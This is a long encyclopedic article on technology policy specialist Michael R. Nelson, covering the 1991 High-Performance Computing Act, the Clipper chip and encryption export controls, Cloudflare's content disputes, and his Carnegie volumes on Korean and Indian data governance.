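# Michael R. Nelson on AI governance and the lessons of internet governance

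## Who is Michael R. Nelson?

Michael R. Nelson is an American technology policy specialist. He has worked on internet policy since the late 1980s, first in the US Senate and the Clinton White House, then at IBM, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare, and later at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. His field is internet governance, the rules, standards and institutions that coordinate the internet, from technical protocols to public policy. Only a small part of his published work is about artificial intelligence. His experience is relevant to AI mainly because people who want rules for AI often look to the internet for a precedent, and Nelson helped make some of the early internet policy.

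### Government, industry and teaching

Nelson has a bachelor's degree from Caltech and a doctorate from MIT. From 1988 to 1993 he was a professional staff member of the Senate's Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space, chaired by Al Gore. Committee staff draft bills, prepare hearings and negotiate wording for their members. According to the Internet Governance Forum's profile *Nelson, Michael*, he was the lead Senate staffer for the High-Performance Computing Act, the 1991 law that funded supercomputers and research networks.

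Gore became vice president in 1993, and Nelson followed him to the White House. As special assistant for information technology in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, he worked with Gore and the president's science adviser on the Global Information Infrastructure, the administration's plan to extend high-speed networks worldwide. He also worked on encryption and electronic commerce. He then became director for technology policy at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies. There he helped write policies to encourage online trade and the spread of new technologies.

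He worked at IBM from July 1998 to 2007, according to *Michael Nelson*, a profile from the Global Federation of Competitiveness Councils (GFCC). He was director of internet technology and strategy. His team worked with university researchers on what IBM called the Next Generation Internet, helped shape its technical standards, and explained the company's plans to customers, officials and reporters.

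In January 2009 he began teaching internet and technology policy in Georgetown University's Communication, Culture, and Technology program. He taught while holding other jobs, and his Cloudflare author page, *Michael Nelson*, still lists him as an adjunct professor. He was a senior technology and telecommunications analyst at Bloomberg Government, which sells research on federal policy, and then a principal technology policy strategist at Microsoft. In early 2015 he moved to Cloudflare, a young company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and absorb attacks. The Carnegie Endowment's biography, *Michael R. Nelson*, credits him with starting Cloudflare's global public policy office, while the consultancy sparks & honey, which had him on its advisory board, describes the office he launched as the Washington one in its own *Michael Nelson*.

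### Roles at Carnegie

Nelson has held three positions at Carnegie, and old biographies that give the earlier ones are still online. He was first a senior fellow and director of the Technology and International Affairs Program. The program's founding director was Katherine Charlet, whose appointment Carnegie announced in July 2017 in *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program*. By 2022 the director was Marjory Blumenthal, who came from the research organization RAND, and the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal* gives her that title.

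His second position was senior fellow in Carnegie's Asia Program, the title he has in the International Institute of Communications' *Michael R. Nelson*. *Michael Nelson*, published by the Canadian digital government conference FWD50, gives the same title in its heading, but its text still places him in the technology program, probably because someone reused an older biography. He has since become a nonresident scholar in the Asia Program, as Carnegie lists him in 2026. He has also edited Carnegie volumes on data and technical standards in Asia.

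Michael Nelson is easy to confuse with Arthur Nelson, who co-authored Carnegie's *International Strategy to Better Protect the Global Financial System Against Cyber Threats* (2020). Arthur Nelson is now co-director of the technology program that Michael Nelson once directed, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson*. Michael Nelson's biography lists his areas of expertise as global governance, civil society, technology, security and Asia, and includes no work on finance.

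### Who governs the internet

The internet consists of many separate networks that agree to exchange traffic, and no single authority runs it. A handful of bodies with very different powers manage what those networks have to share.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes protocols, the technical rules that let one machine interpret another's data. Its participants are mostly engineers, but anyone may join, and the group settles questions by rough consensus instead of a vote. The IETF can decide the text of a standard, but it cannot make anyone adopt it. The standards engineer Mark Nottingham concludes in *Tech Regulation* that where standards are voluntary, the strongest move may be to stay out.

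Web encryption shows how slowly a voluntary standard can spread. HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, dates from the mid-1990s, but only about 30 percent of the most popular websites had adopted it by late 2015, according to the moderator of the Internet Governance Forum panel *Law enforcement in a world where encryption is ubiquitous* (2015, live captions). Ted Hardie of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, told the panel that engineers wanted encryption on by default. He expected most of the change to take another five to ten years.

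The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has stronger powers over a narrower subject. It coordinates the domain name system, which turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. ICANN contracts with registries, which keep the master list for an ending such as .org, and with registrars, which sell names to the public. Both need these contracts to stay in business, so ICANN can enforce its rules in a way the IETF cannot. Content, however, is outside its mission. At a 2017 Internet Governance Forum workshop, *Content Regulation and Private Ordering at Internet Governance Institutions*, ICANN board member Becky Burr said she would refuse if anyone asked ICANN to tell registries what to take down.

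In practice, the line is less clear. Annemarie Bridy, a law professor at the University of Idaho, told the workshop that ICANN had put a new clause into its contracts in 2013. Digital Watch's *Content regulation and private ordering at internet governance institutions* (2017) identifies it as Specification 11 of the agreement for new domain endings. The clause makes registries pass a ban on piracy and counterfeiting down the chain to whoever buys a name, with suspension of the name as a possible penalty. Copyright owners read it as a duty to act on their complaints. Burr answered that ICANN had never stepped in to judge whether anyone was enforcing the ban. The dispute matters because, as a speaker from an Irish hosting company pointed out, a registrar that does not also host a site can only turn off the whole domain, so one bad page can take everything else at that name offline.

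Nelson sat on the advisory group that plans the program of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting that makes no binding decisions. He argued for the forum's value in *What is Internet Governance and Why Does it Matter?* (2015), a post for his employer, Cloudflare. He wrote that the forum negotiates no treaties, but that what people learn there can influence company strategy, proposed standards and national policy, and that a hallway conversation can start a new project. His claim is plausible but hard to test. The 2015 meeting in João Pessoa, Brazil, had 167 sessions, and Nelson named no policy that any of them had changed.

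All of these bodies practice multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments take part. Under multilateral governance, only governments decide, through treaties or intergovernmental bodies such as the UN's International Telecommunication Union. The multistakeholder approach includes the people who build and run the networks, and it can reach difficult decisions. A speaker at the 2017 workshop recalled that people with very different opinions had agreed on terms for moving authority over ICANN's functions away from the US government. But nobody elected the companies that attend, and a forum like the IGF cannot bind those who disagree. Governments can compel compliance, and voters can remove some governments, but others would use that power to censor. Sanja Kelly of Freedom House, which monitors political rights, told the encryption panel that authorities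 in much of the world were already trying to limit encryption.

Nelson clearly preferred the "foresters" in a clash he described on Cloudflare's blog. Foresters want a healthy ecosystem and leave the choice of species alone, while "gardeners" want to choose what grows and pull up the rest. He conceded that the gardeners had an advantage in argument because they could point to existing weeds, such as hate speech and the loss of privacy, while the foresters could not predict what freedom would produce. Governments were about to decide at the UN whether to renew the IGF's mandate, and Nelson feared they might turn the forum into a place where they set the agenda. They renewed the mandate, and the IGF remains a forum for discussion only.

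The metaphor conflates who should decide with how much anyone should decide. These are separate questions, since ICANN is a multistakeholder body that writes detailed contracts, while a government acting alone may choose not to intervene in a market. Nelson found gardeners in businesses, nonprofit groups and governments, so his two camps describe attitudes to planning better than they describe institutions.

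### Speaking for Cloudflare

IBM, Microsoft and Cloudflare all had a commercial stake in light regulation of the internet. Readers may want to weigh that when Nelson argues for leaving choices to the market, though it isn't evidence that an employer shaped his views. The stake is sometimes easy to see. In *Cloudflare comments on Draft 1.1*, Nelson (2017) asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to cover distributed denial-of-service attacks in its revised cybersecurity guide. These attacks flood a site with traffic from many machines until it fails. The request was reasonable because the draft did not mention them, and six months earlier the Mirai attacks had used internet-connected devices to bring down key parts of the domain name system. Nelson added that a third-party cloud service, which Cloudflare sells, would often be the best and cheapest defense.

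On the 2015 encryption panel, Nelson was part of a dispute over how police should work once everyone encrypts everything. Frank Pace, a sergeant in the Phoenix police, explained that investigators usually need data at rest, such as the messages and photographs on a suspect's phone, and that almost every violent crime case now involved a mobile device. Pace suggested that trusted third parties hold spare keys, and said he was not asking for a new back door.

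Nelson had once argued the government's side of the encryption debate. His job at the White House had been to persuade industry to accept the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. "It did not work," he told the panel. By then he opposed back doors and represented a company that protected about 4 million websites and offered free encryption to any customer who wanted it. He still took the danger seriously, and worried that an attack worse than September 11 would turn out to involve encrypted messages and that politicians would rush to ban encryption. He thought police should instead learn to use data from digital cash, sensors and connected cars, with proper warrants, because this didn't require breaking encryption.

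A participant objected that this swapped one invasion of privacy for another. It also solves only part of Pace's problem, since a car's location record doesn't show what two suspects wrote to each other. The argument against spare keys was stronger. Another participant noted that thieves had recently stolen the US government's database of its employees, and said they would steal the keys too. Pace, who was holding the letter telling him his information was in that breach, agreed that people inside government shared the distrust.

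Nelson's writing for Cloudflare on freedom of speech dealt with governments that cut off people's internet access. When The Gambia was offline for 39 hours around its presidential election in December 2016, he suggested on the company's blog that the blackout might have angered voters and helped defeat Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years. The election result alone cannot confirm this. Government blackouts are easy for a network company to oppose, because they harm both its business and its customers' freedom to speak.

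Complaints about what Cloudflare's own customers publish are harder to deal with, and people other than Nelson spoke for the company on those. As a reverse proxy, Cloudflare receives a visitor's request first and passes it to the server that hosts the site, so outsiders see Cloudflare's address and not the host's. In 2016 the American film and record industries complained to US trade officials that pirate sites were using this to hide. Cloudflare's general counsel, Doug Kramer, replied that the company hosted nothing and could not block a website, according to WIPR's *US company responds to Notorious Markets list recommendations*. He wrote that the industries had named 48 sites, requested the host's details for 27 of them, and received those details within hours. TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Doesn’t Want to Become the ‘Piracy Police’* describes a company white paper on liability that warned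 against forcing intermediaries "to act as judge and jury".

In August 2017 the chief executive, Matthew Prince, acted as both. He ended service to the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, after the people behind it claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. In Cloudflare's statement, *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, he called his decision dangerous. By the end of November the company had received more than 7,000 requests to remove other material, according to New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017). Kevin Bankston of New America, a Washington policy institute, said that by showing Cloudflare could drop a site, Prince had helped everyone who wanted to make it do more. Brian Cute, who spoke for the .org registry at the 2017 workshop, objected that an executive who wakes up one morning and drops a site has followed no process. Prince largely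 agreed that companies so deep in the network should not make such choices, and he assigned Cloudflare's policy team to look for an answer, according to Cloudflare (2019).

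## What did the internet policy he worked on in the 1990s do?

Nelson spent the first decade of his policy career in government, before any company paid him to work on internet policy. In those years the federal government funded research networks, urged companies to build commercial ones, and mostly chose not to regulate what they built. The exception was encryption, where it tried to decide which technology people would use. Nelson's own contribution is hard to measure because he was a staff member, and staff members seldom sign what they write.

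### The High-Performance Computing Act

Gore introduced his first version of the bill in 1988, the year Nelson joined the subcommittee's staff. The final version, the *High-Performance Computing Act of 1991*, became law on December 9, 1991. It set up a coordinated federal program to keep the United States ahead in high-performance computing, which covered supercomputers, their software and the networks that let distant researchers use them. It assigned the work to agencies that already funded research, including the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Departments of Energy and Commerce.

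In *Statement of Senator Al Gore*, Gore (1991) told a hearing that March that the bill would roughly double federal research spending on supercomputers, software and fast networks. He thought the most important part was a National Research and Education Network, which would connect more than a million people at over a thousand colleges, laboratories and hospitals.

The National Science Foundation already funded a research network, NSFNET. The Act required the foundation to upgrade it, help regional networks expand and let other federal agencies connect. Congress authorized $213 million for the foundation's part of the program in fiscal year 1992, rising to $413 million in 1996, according to *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the US Code. The five-year total was about $1.55 billion, but that overstates the new money. The sums came out of amounts that other laws authorized for the foundation,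 and Congress still had to approve the spending each year.

President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the Democratic senator's bill. He praised it as an example of government, industry and academia working together (*Remarks Signing High Performance Computing Act 1991*, Bush Library, 1991). By the mid-1990s, ten agencies were sharing more than $1 billion a year, according to the Clinton White House.

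Some of the progress that politicians later linked to the program came too early for the Act to have caused it. The first links of the ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet, carried 56,000 bits per second. By the early 1990s, when the Act's money was only starting to arrive, NSFNET's main lines already carried 45 million, about 800 times as much.

The Mosaic browser is a better example of what the Act paid for. According to the White House, researchers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois developed it in 1993 with money from the program. The World Wide Web already existed, having been created at CERN, a physics laboratory in Switzerland, but Mosaic made it easy to use and could handle images, video and sound as well as text. Within a year, more than a million copies were in use. The White House had an interest in crediting the Act,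 since Gore was by then vice president, but the link between the Act and the browser is direct. Marc Andreessen, who worked on Mosaic and went on to co-found Netscape, later said that private industry would have taken years longer to produce it.

The planned network turned out to be much too small. Gore had hoped it would reach a million people at research institutions. A few years later, tens of millions of people used the internet every day, on thousands of networks funded mostly with private money.

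### The national and global plans

The Clinton administration took office in 1993 with a wider goal, a national information infrastructure that would reach homes, schools, firms and government offices. Most people knew it as the information superhighway. Gore had long compared data networks to roads. In 1989 he told the Senate that the market could not have built the interstate highways, and that the government would have to be a catalyst for data networks too.

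By April 1993 the division of labor between government and companies was clearer. The White House (1993) proposed to spend more than $5 billion over four years on the high-performance computing program. The government would use the money to develop and demonstrate new technology. Federal policy would then encourage companies to deploy it, so the public would not own a national network as it owns the interstates.

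Gore took the plan abroad on March 21, 1994, at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Buenos Aires. Delegations from 133 countries attended, according to the ITU's *Buenos Aires Declaration on Global Telecommunication Development for the 21st Century* (1994). Gore (1994) asked them to help create the Global Information Infrastructure (GII) and proposed basing it on private investment, competition, flexible regulation, open access and universal service.

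Private investment was a lot to ask in 1994, because the state owned the telephone company in much of the world. Governments would have to sell it or let in outside capital. Argentina had already done so, and Lopez Recalde (1994) reported in *Gore, Menem Discuss Privatization and Deregulation* that Gore and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, both praised the results. Competition meant licensing rivals so that a private monopoly did not replace a public one. Flexible regulation meant rules that could keep up as telephone, television and data services merged.

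Open access required the owner of a network to carry other companies' services on fair terms. Universal service meant an affordable connection for people in poor or remote places. A free market doesn't guarantee either, because a network owner often gains by shutting out rivals, and a cable to a distant village may never pay for itself. So although the plan favored markets, it also required governments to be ready to regulate or subsidize.

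Open access probably mattered a good deal in the United States, though no one can know what would have happened without it. Most households first went online by telephone. The phone company had to connect their calls to any internet provider they chose, including those that competed with its own service, so a new provider could start up without laying wires to homes.

American officials kept promoting the five principles for years. In a 1999 speech published by the State Department's International Information Programs, William Kennard, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said "hands-off" policies had helped create a fully competitive market, though he was judging his own government's work. After a trip to Africa, he had also started an initiative to help extend networks in developing countries, which suggests that he didn't expect private investors to reach everywhere on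 their own.

Nelson worked on the global plan, but his Carnegie Endowment biography does not say he wrote Gore's speech or chose the principles.

### The Clipper chip

Nelson's work on encryption is better documented, because the fight over it was public and some of his messages are still online. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a long number, can read it. Governments dominated the field until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how strangers could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and strong encryption became practical for businesses and ordinary people.

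This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the FBI, which taps telephones. In the early 1990s AT&T was preparing to sell a phone with strong encryption for $1,195. The NSA persuaded the company to use a different chip, called Clipper, according to The New York Times' *Battle of the Clipper Chip* (1994). The agency had already taken the idea to the first Bush administration, which left the decision to its successor. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced Clipper as a voluntary program on April 16, less than three months after Clinton took office.

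Clipper depended on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a spare key. A workstation at the chip's manufacturer generated a key for every chip, split it into two parts and wrote the parts onto separate floppy disks. Couriers took one set of disks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department, and each agency locked its set in a safe. During a call, the chip scrambled the conversation with a classified algorithm called Skipjack and sent a signal that identified which spare key would unlock the call. An investigator with legal authority, normally a court order, could then get both parts, combine them and listen. One part alone was useless, so a dishonest official at either agency could not eavesdrop.

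The government could not make anyone buy Clipper, so it used its power as a customer and as a regulator of exports. It promised to buy thousands of the phones, starting with 9,000 for the FBI, and to exempt them from export limits on strong encryption. Large orders would cut the price of a chip from $30 to perhaps $10, and companies that dealt with the government would want phones that worked with the government's. Officials hoped the market would adopt Clipper as a de facto standard.

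Officials had a reasonable answer to the usual objection that no competent criminal would use a phone the police could tap. They knew they couldn't eliminate strong encryption, but they wanted to stop it from becoming routine. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel, worried that within ten years every phone over $75 would have an encryption button, and even careless criminals would be safe from wiretaps. Judges had authorized only 919 wiretaps in 1993, but police considered them essential. Officials also argued that terrorists would still need Clipper to talk to banks and suppliers if everyone else had it.

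Few people outside government found this convincing. NIST asked for comments and received 320, of which 2 were supportive. The administration still adopted Clipper as a government standard on February 4, 1994. "This is the Bosnia of telecommunications," Nelson told The New York Times, which took him to mean that officials knew they were alienating their natural allies but saw no alternative. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans, taken a few weeks after the decision, in which 80 percent opposed Clipper once the pollsters had told them about it.

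Six days after the administration adopted the plan, Gore criticized the choice of key holders at a meeting of outside advisers. McCandlish (1994), in *FLASH*, passed on an account from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to that account, Gore wanted the courts or trusted private agents to hold the keys, and Nelson said there was real interest in a software version.

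Nelson posted a correction the next day. He wrote that Gore had said Clipper could be improved, but had not indicated that he was reconsidering decisions "he and other top officials" had just made. This was hard to reconcile with what Gore had told a reporter, Jayne Levin, at the same meeting. Gore told her that nobody at the top had vetted the choice of NIST and Treasury as key holders, that he had "raised hell" about it, and that it would change. Levin (1994) had the remarks on tape. Cook (1994), in *Would Mike Nelson Please Explain His Mission?*, accused Nelson of spin. The accusation seems fair about the key holders, although Nelson was right that Gore still supported the general idea. Couriers were still delivering keys to the same two agencies in June.

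Gore retreated further in July. In a letter to Representative Maria Cantwell, who had introduced a bill to loosen export controls, he offered to work with industry on a cheaper system. It would be voluntary and exportable, could run in software and would not rely on a classified algorithm, according to the text preserved by Elon University. News reports called this a reversal, but EPIC (1994), a privacy group, pointed out that Gore still asked for key escrow. He had, however, given up the secret algorithm and the dependence on a special chip, two of the main reasons buyers distrusted Clipper.

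### Why Clipper failed

Some twenty years later, while working for Cloudflare, Nelson gave his own explanation in *Clinton, clipper and crypto*, an article in The Hill. He called encryption by far the hardest issue of his four years at the White House, partly because much of the information was highly classified. No one but the government bought phones with the Clipper chip, he wrote. The chip was expensive, used too much power and came from one small company. Only a handful of experts had been able to test its algorithm, so people suspected a second, hidden back door for the intelligence agencies. It was also unclear whether the US government would share keys with foreign governments, which was a serious problem for a product meant for export.

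The computer scientist Matt Blaze, however, writes that Clipper failed because of technical flaws rather than privacy concerns. He found one such flaw in 1994, as a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories. A user could tamper with the signal that identified the spare key, so that the phone still worked with any other Clipper phone but a wiretapper could not find the key. This ruined the argument about terrorists, who could now call their banks on a Clipper phone and keep the calls secret from wiretappers.

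Blaze probably overstates how much the flaw contributed to Clipper's failure. The hostile comments and the bad poll came before he published it, and a phone that police could reliably tap would still have been hard to sell to people who didn't trust the police with the keys. Unlike Nelson, he points out that Clipper was unreliable even for the agencies that wanted it. He also notes that ordinary computers could already encrypt in software about as well as expensive special chips could. Buyers therefore had an alternative that the government had no practical way to take away.

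Nelson's article is more critical of Clipper than anything he said in public at the time. He may have become more critical in hindsight, or he may have had to defend White House policy while he worked there. Either way, the article is better evidence of what he learned than of what he argued for inside the government in 1993.

### The end of export controls

Clipper was voluntary, but the export rules behind it were mandatory. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, while the law treated encryption for export as a munition. The NSA had the final say on exports and generally approved only products with weak protection. Software companies did not want to maintain two versions, so they often sold the weak one to everybody. Export law therefore lowered security inside the United States as well, without Congress having to vote for it.

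The rules did little to keep strong encryption away from foreigners. A software trade association counted 340 encryption products from foreign companies. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an engineer in Colorado, gave away an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. One of the first recipients put it on a computer connected to the internet, and it spread abroad. Customs agents visited Zimmermann, and in 1993 he learned that a grand jury was investigating him, but by then no one could stop the program from spreading.

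The government removed the main controls on mass-market and open-source encryption at the beginning of 2000 and relaxed the rules again in 2004. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Bankston (2015) told a House committee that policymakers, including Congress, had rejected key escrow two decades earlier. Blaze says that Congress held hearings in the 1990s but never voted on any encryption law, and that the executive branch changed the rules by itself. Blaze's version is more specific and fits the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Information Technology Policy* (1999), which still listed encryption among the issues before Congress in January 1999. Bankston was also trying to persuade members of Congress, so he had a reason to remind them of a good decision by their predecessors.

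The government did not bring the controls back after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Blaze, the second Bush administration made no serious attempt to restrict the public's use of strong encryption.

### The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which set out how governments should treat business on the internet. Ira Magaziner led the work, according to Rinehart's *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024). Nelson's job at the White House included electronic commerce, so he may well have contributed to the early discussions. But he arrived in 1993 and says he spent four years there, so he had probably left before the Framework came out, and Rinehart does not mention him.

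The first of the Framework's five principles was that the private sector should lead. Where people had to act together, governments should prefer industry self-regulation. They should avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules, and should not assume that 60 years of telephone, radio and television law fitted the internet. Any laws that did apply should be simple, predictable and consistent across countries. Governments' remaining jobs included protecting competition, privacy and intellectual property, preventing fraud and helping to settle disputes.

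The administration did not fully follow its own advice. It told other governments to avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce while it was still restricting exports of the encryption that makes online payments safe. It continued to do so for more than two years afterward.

Rinehart argues that American internet companies flourished because the government kept to that short list of jobs. This is plausible, since a startup with a handful of employees can't afford to comply with much regulation. But the effect of the government's restraint is hard to separate from everything else that helped, including public research money and a large domestic market. eBay was already two years old when the Framework appeared, and Amazon was also in business, so the Framework can't explain why such companies started, though restraint may have helped them grow.

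Officials foresaw some of the harms that followed. They knew weak privacy protection was a risk, but left it to the companies that collected the data. The Framework listed privacy as a proper concern of government. Two years later, Kennard said internet privacy still needed attention, but that the private sector should lead on that too.

The government was less prepared for how large a few of those companies would become. The Framework credited the internet's success partly to its decentralized nature. Its principles included a general duty to ensure competition, but did not address the possibility that a few firms might dominate it. Apple, Google, Facebook and Amazon have since become some of the most valuable companies on the stock market. Even Rinehart, who opposes heavier regulation, accepts that experience with social media has changed the politics of the subject. Private leadership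 also meant that companies would decide what stayed online, as Matthew Prince did with the Daily Stormer.

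## What do his Carnegie volumes say about data, standards and a divided internet?

In the 1990s Nelson worked for an administration that wanted the private sector to lead. He later edited three volumes for the Carnegie Endowment about Asian governments that took a larger role, and he admires much of what they did. His co-editor was Evan A. Feigenbaum, a former State Department official who oversees Carnegie's work on Asia. *The Korean Way With Data* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2021) covers South Korea's policies on online identity, cyber defense and the transfer of data abroad. *Data Governance, Asian Alternatives* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2022) also covers India. *Korea's Path to Digital Leadership* (Feigenbaum and Nelson, 2024) covers technical standards and includes grades for four countries' digital policies.

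The two editors wrote the introductions together, and Nelson also wrote or co-wrote chapters on network fees, digital policy in general and the United States. Specialists, most of them Korean or Indian, wrote the rest and are often more critical of their governments than the editors are. The Korea Foundation, which promotes Korea abroad, supported the first two volumes.

### The argument against two digital spheres

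Feigenbaum and Nelson disagree with the many commentators who expected the rivalry between the United States and China to split the digital world in two, with each power setting the rules for its own side. They also disagree with those who described the split as a contest between democracies, which rely on open markets, and autocracies, which rely on state control.

Feigenbaum and Nelson argued in 2021 that Korea, a successful democracy with an active state, could offer a "third way" for other countries to learn from. They contrast two approaches that have competed for decades. One leaves room for users and start-ups and respects human rights, while the other lets governments decide which technologies develop and which companies profit. The United States sees itself as the champion of the first, and China practices much of the second, but many democracies mix the two, for instance by backing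 large national companies.

The volumes' best evidence against a simple split between democracies and autocracies comes from the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where Japan's prime minister, Abe Shinzo, promoted an initiative called "data free flow with trust". India and Indonesia, two democracies that Washington regards as important partners, refused to sign. Smriti Parsheera, who wrote the second volume's chapter on India's data flows, adds that China and Russia joined the talks.

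The editors write that Washington and Beijing distrust each other's ideas about regulation, and that each has sometimes coerced other countries to keep them from moving closer to its rival. In 2024 Feigenbaum and Nelson added that Washington, and to a lesser extent Brussels, had come to see Chinese dominance of commercial technology as a security threat and wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting global standards. Many other countries did not share that aim and wanted standards that suited their own markets.

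### Checking identity online

Korea spent two decades trying to let people prove who they are online, and most of its attempts failed. Jang GyeHyun and Lim Jong-in of Korea University describe these attempts in the first volume. Every Korean has a 13-digit resident registration number that reveals the holder's date of birth and sex. In a 2003 survey, 447 of 448 websites asked for it. In 2008 a breach at the shopping site Auction exposed millions of users' records, and in 2012 the government banned websites from collecting the number.

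By then the government had introduced a replacement, the I-PIN, a separate identifier that credit bureaus issued for use online. People found it inconvenient. In 2015 hackers broke into the public version of the system and produced 750,000 fraudulent I-PINs, and the government later abandoned it.

The government also required a digital certificate for online banking and for payments above 300,000 won, about $265. Jang and Lim find no fault with the certificate's design, but security companies built the software for it on ActiveX, a Microsoft add-on that worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows. The software needed administrator access to the user's computer, which created new security holes, and it didn't work on smartphones. Jang and Lim think the mandate probably delayed better methods by five years or more. The government dropped the requirement for banking and payments by March 2015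 and ended the certificate's privileged legal status in 2020.

A simpler method finally caught on. In December 2012 regulators allowed three mobile phone companies to confirm identities. A website sends the company a request, the company texts a code to the customer's phone, and the customer types it in. Seven credit card companies began offering similar checks in 2018. These companies already knew who their customers were, and the customers already had the phones and cards. Feigenbaum and Nelson conclude that governments should accept the tools people use for banking and shopping instead of building special ones for government services.

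The editors hope for technology that can confirm a person's age or nationality without revealing a name. The Korean system is less private because its services pass personal details to the website, along with a code computed from the registration number. Each person's code is the same on every site, so companies could use it to match their records about that person.

Korea also tried to improve online behavior by requiring large websites, from July 2007, to verify users' real names before letting them post. A government survey found that malicious comments fell only from 15.8 to 13.9 percent of the total. Another study compared ten-day periods before and after the rule and found a similarly small fall in slanderous posts, while the number of internet addresses dropped from 2,585 to 737. The rule seems to have driven away far more people than it persuaded to behave better. Google avoided it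 by turning off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube, and users got around that by changing their country settings. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012.

Feigenbaum and Nelson see Korea's willingness to change course as a strength and give its presidents much of the credit. They write that presidential intervention stopped the use of both the registration number and the I-PIN. Jang and Lim give presidents a smaller role. In their account, data breaches discredited the registration number, the I-PIN ended because few people used it, and judges ended the real-name rule. Presidents mattered most in the campaign against the certificate.

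### Defending against attacks

Korea's cyber defenses also developed by trial and error, usually after an attack. Jang and Lim cite an estimate that attacks in 2009 and 2013 cost the economy $746 million, and write that most major attacks since 2009 probably came from North Korea. In the volume's chapter on cyber defense, So Jeong Kim and Sunha Bae of the National Security Research Institute explain that each major attack led to new measures, but these overlapped, and the government did not publish a full national strategy until 2019. The plan that followed listed 100 tasks without indicating which were most urgent.

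Mandatory backups are the most promising policy in the chapter. After an internet disruption in 2003, the central government began backing up its data, and in 2004 it required local governments to do the same. Other countries could easily copy the policy, because it doesn't depend on any Korean institution or technology.

The evidence that Korea's defenses improved is encouraging but limited. An annual survey of 130 government agencies found that damaging attacks became rarer even as total attacks rose. Kim and Bae acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect of the policies, so backups may explain only part of the improvement. They also praise the 2019 strategy highly, and Kim helped draft it.

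### Keeping data at home

Data localization is a legal requirement that data be stored or processed inside a country. Governments impose it to protect privacy, help the police get evidence, or keep the economic benefits of data for local companies. A business may then need separate computers in every country it serves, which is much harder for a start-up than for Google.

Korea restricts exports of personal data mainly through consent, according to Nohyoung Park, a law professor at Korea University. A company that wants to give a customer's data to another company abroad must tell the customer who will receive it, why, and for how long, and then get permission. An online service that only hires a foreign company to store or process the data can explain this in its privacy policy instead. Under a principle of reciprocity, Korea can also block transfers to online services based in countries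 that restrict their own data exports, unless a treaty requires the transfer.

Map data is a harder case. Korean law lets the government keep detailed survey data in the country for security reasons, and by 2021 it had not approved any of the many applications from foreign companies. American officials complained that no other significant market had such restrictions. Korea's security argument is unusually good because North Korea is next door, but the rule also protects Korean navigation services from Google.

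Disputes inside each government are as important as those between countries, and what looks like a national model may just reflect which ministry won the most recent one. Feigenbaum and Nelson describe how South Korea's foreign ministry negotiates for free data flows while security agencies and privacy regulators resist them. India has a similar conflict, but the police, who fear losing access to evidence stored abroad, often win there.

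### India's and Korea's approaches to data

In the second volume, the editors, Feigenbaum and Nelson, blame some bad policy on the saying that data is the new oil. Countries have a reason to hoard oil because it is gone once someone burns it, but many people can use the same data at once. They prefer to compare data to air, which flows freely, or to water, some of which people filter, pipe and sell. The water comparison allows for limits on sensitive data. The editors also ask whether a country should have one national water utility or many local ones, and present India as closer to the first and Korea as closer to the second.

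Rahul Matthan and Shreya Ramann describe the India Stack, a set of public systems that India has built on a national scale. The first layer is Aadhaar, a digital identity program that has issued about 1.3 billion cards. Another is an instant payment system that handled 5.9 billion transactions in June 2022. The newest is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which lets people share their own records.

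When a lender wants to see a loan applicant's bank statements, for example, it sends a request to a licensed company called a consent manager, stating what it wants, why, and how long it will keep the data. The consent manager asks the applicant. If she agrees, it forwards a signed request to her bank, which encrypts the statements and sends them through the consent manager to the lender. The consent manager cannot read them. By August 2022 the system had handled more than 1 million such requests.

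The bank keeps its records until the customer approves a transfer, and the system needs no central pool, so the editors' statement that it consolidates data sets is misleading. The bigger weakness was that India had no comprehensive data protection law. In August 2022 the government withdrew the bill that would have created one. The older rules dated from 2011, and regulators had hardly enforced them.

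Korea had plenty of data laws but poor coordination between agencies. Taewoo Nam explains that one ministry oversees public data, another private data, and a statistics agency official figures. These categories made more sense before companies and researchers began combining data from many sources. Agencies measure progress by how many data sets they publish, while businesses complain that much of the data is incomplete or out of date. Officials change jobs every year or two, so few become experts.

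Feigenbaum and Nelson note that hundreds of Korean companies already use government data. Nam writes that most companies have found very little of the data's potential value. Both statements can be true, but Nam's is more useful for judging whether the policy works. The comparison between the two countries is also weaker than it looks, because India's consent system moves personal records at the owner's request, while Korea's open data policy publishes government information for anyone to use. India also has a portal for open government data.

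### How standards spread

Some technical standards win because a formal body approves them, and others, called de facto standards, win because the market adopts them. A government can try to create a de facto standard with money and publicity, but it may fail. Korea developed and generously funded a wireless broadband technology called WiBro, which lost to LTE, the technology behind most 4G phones.

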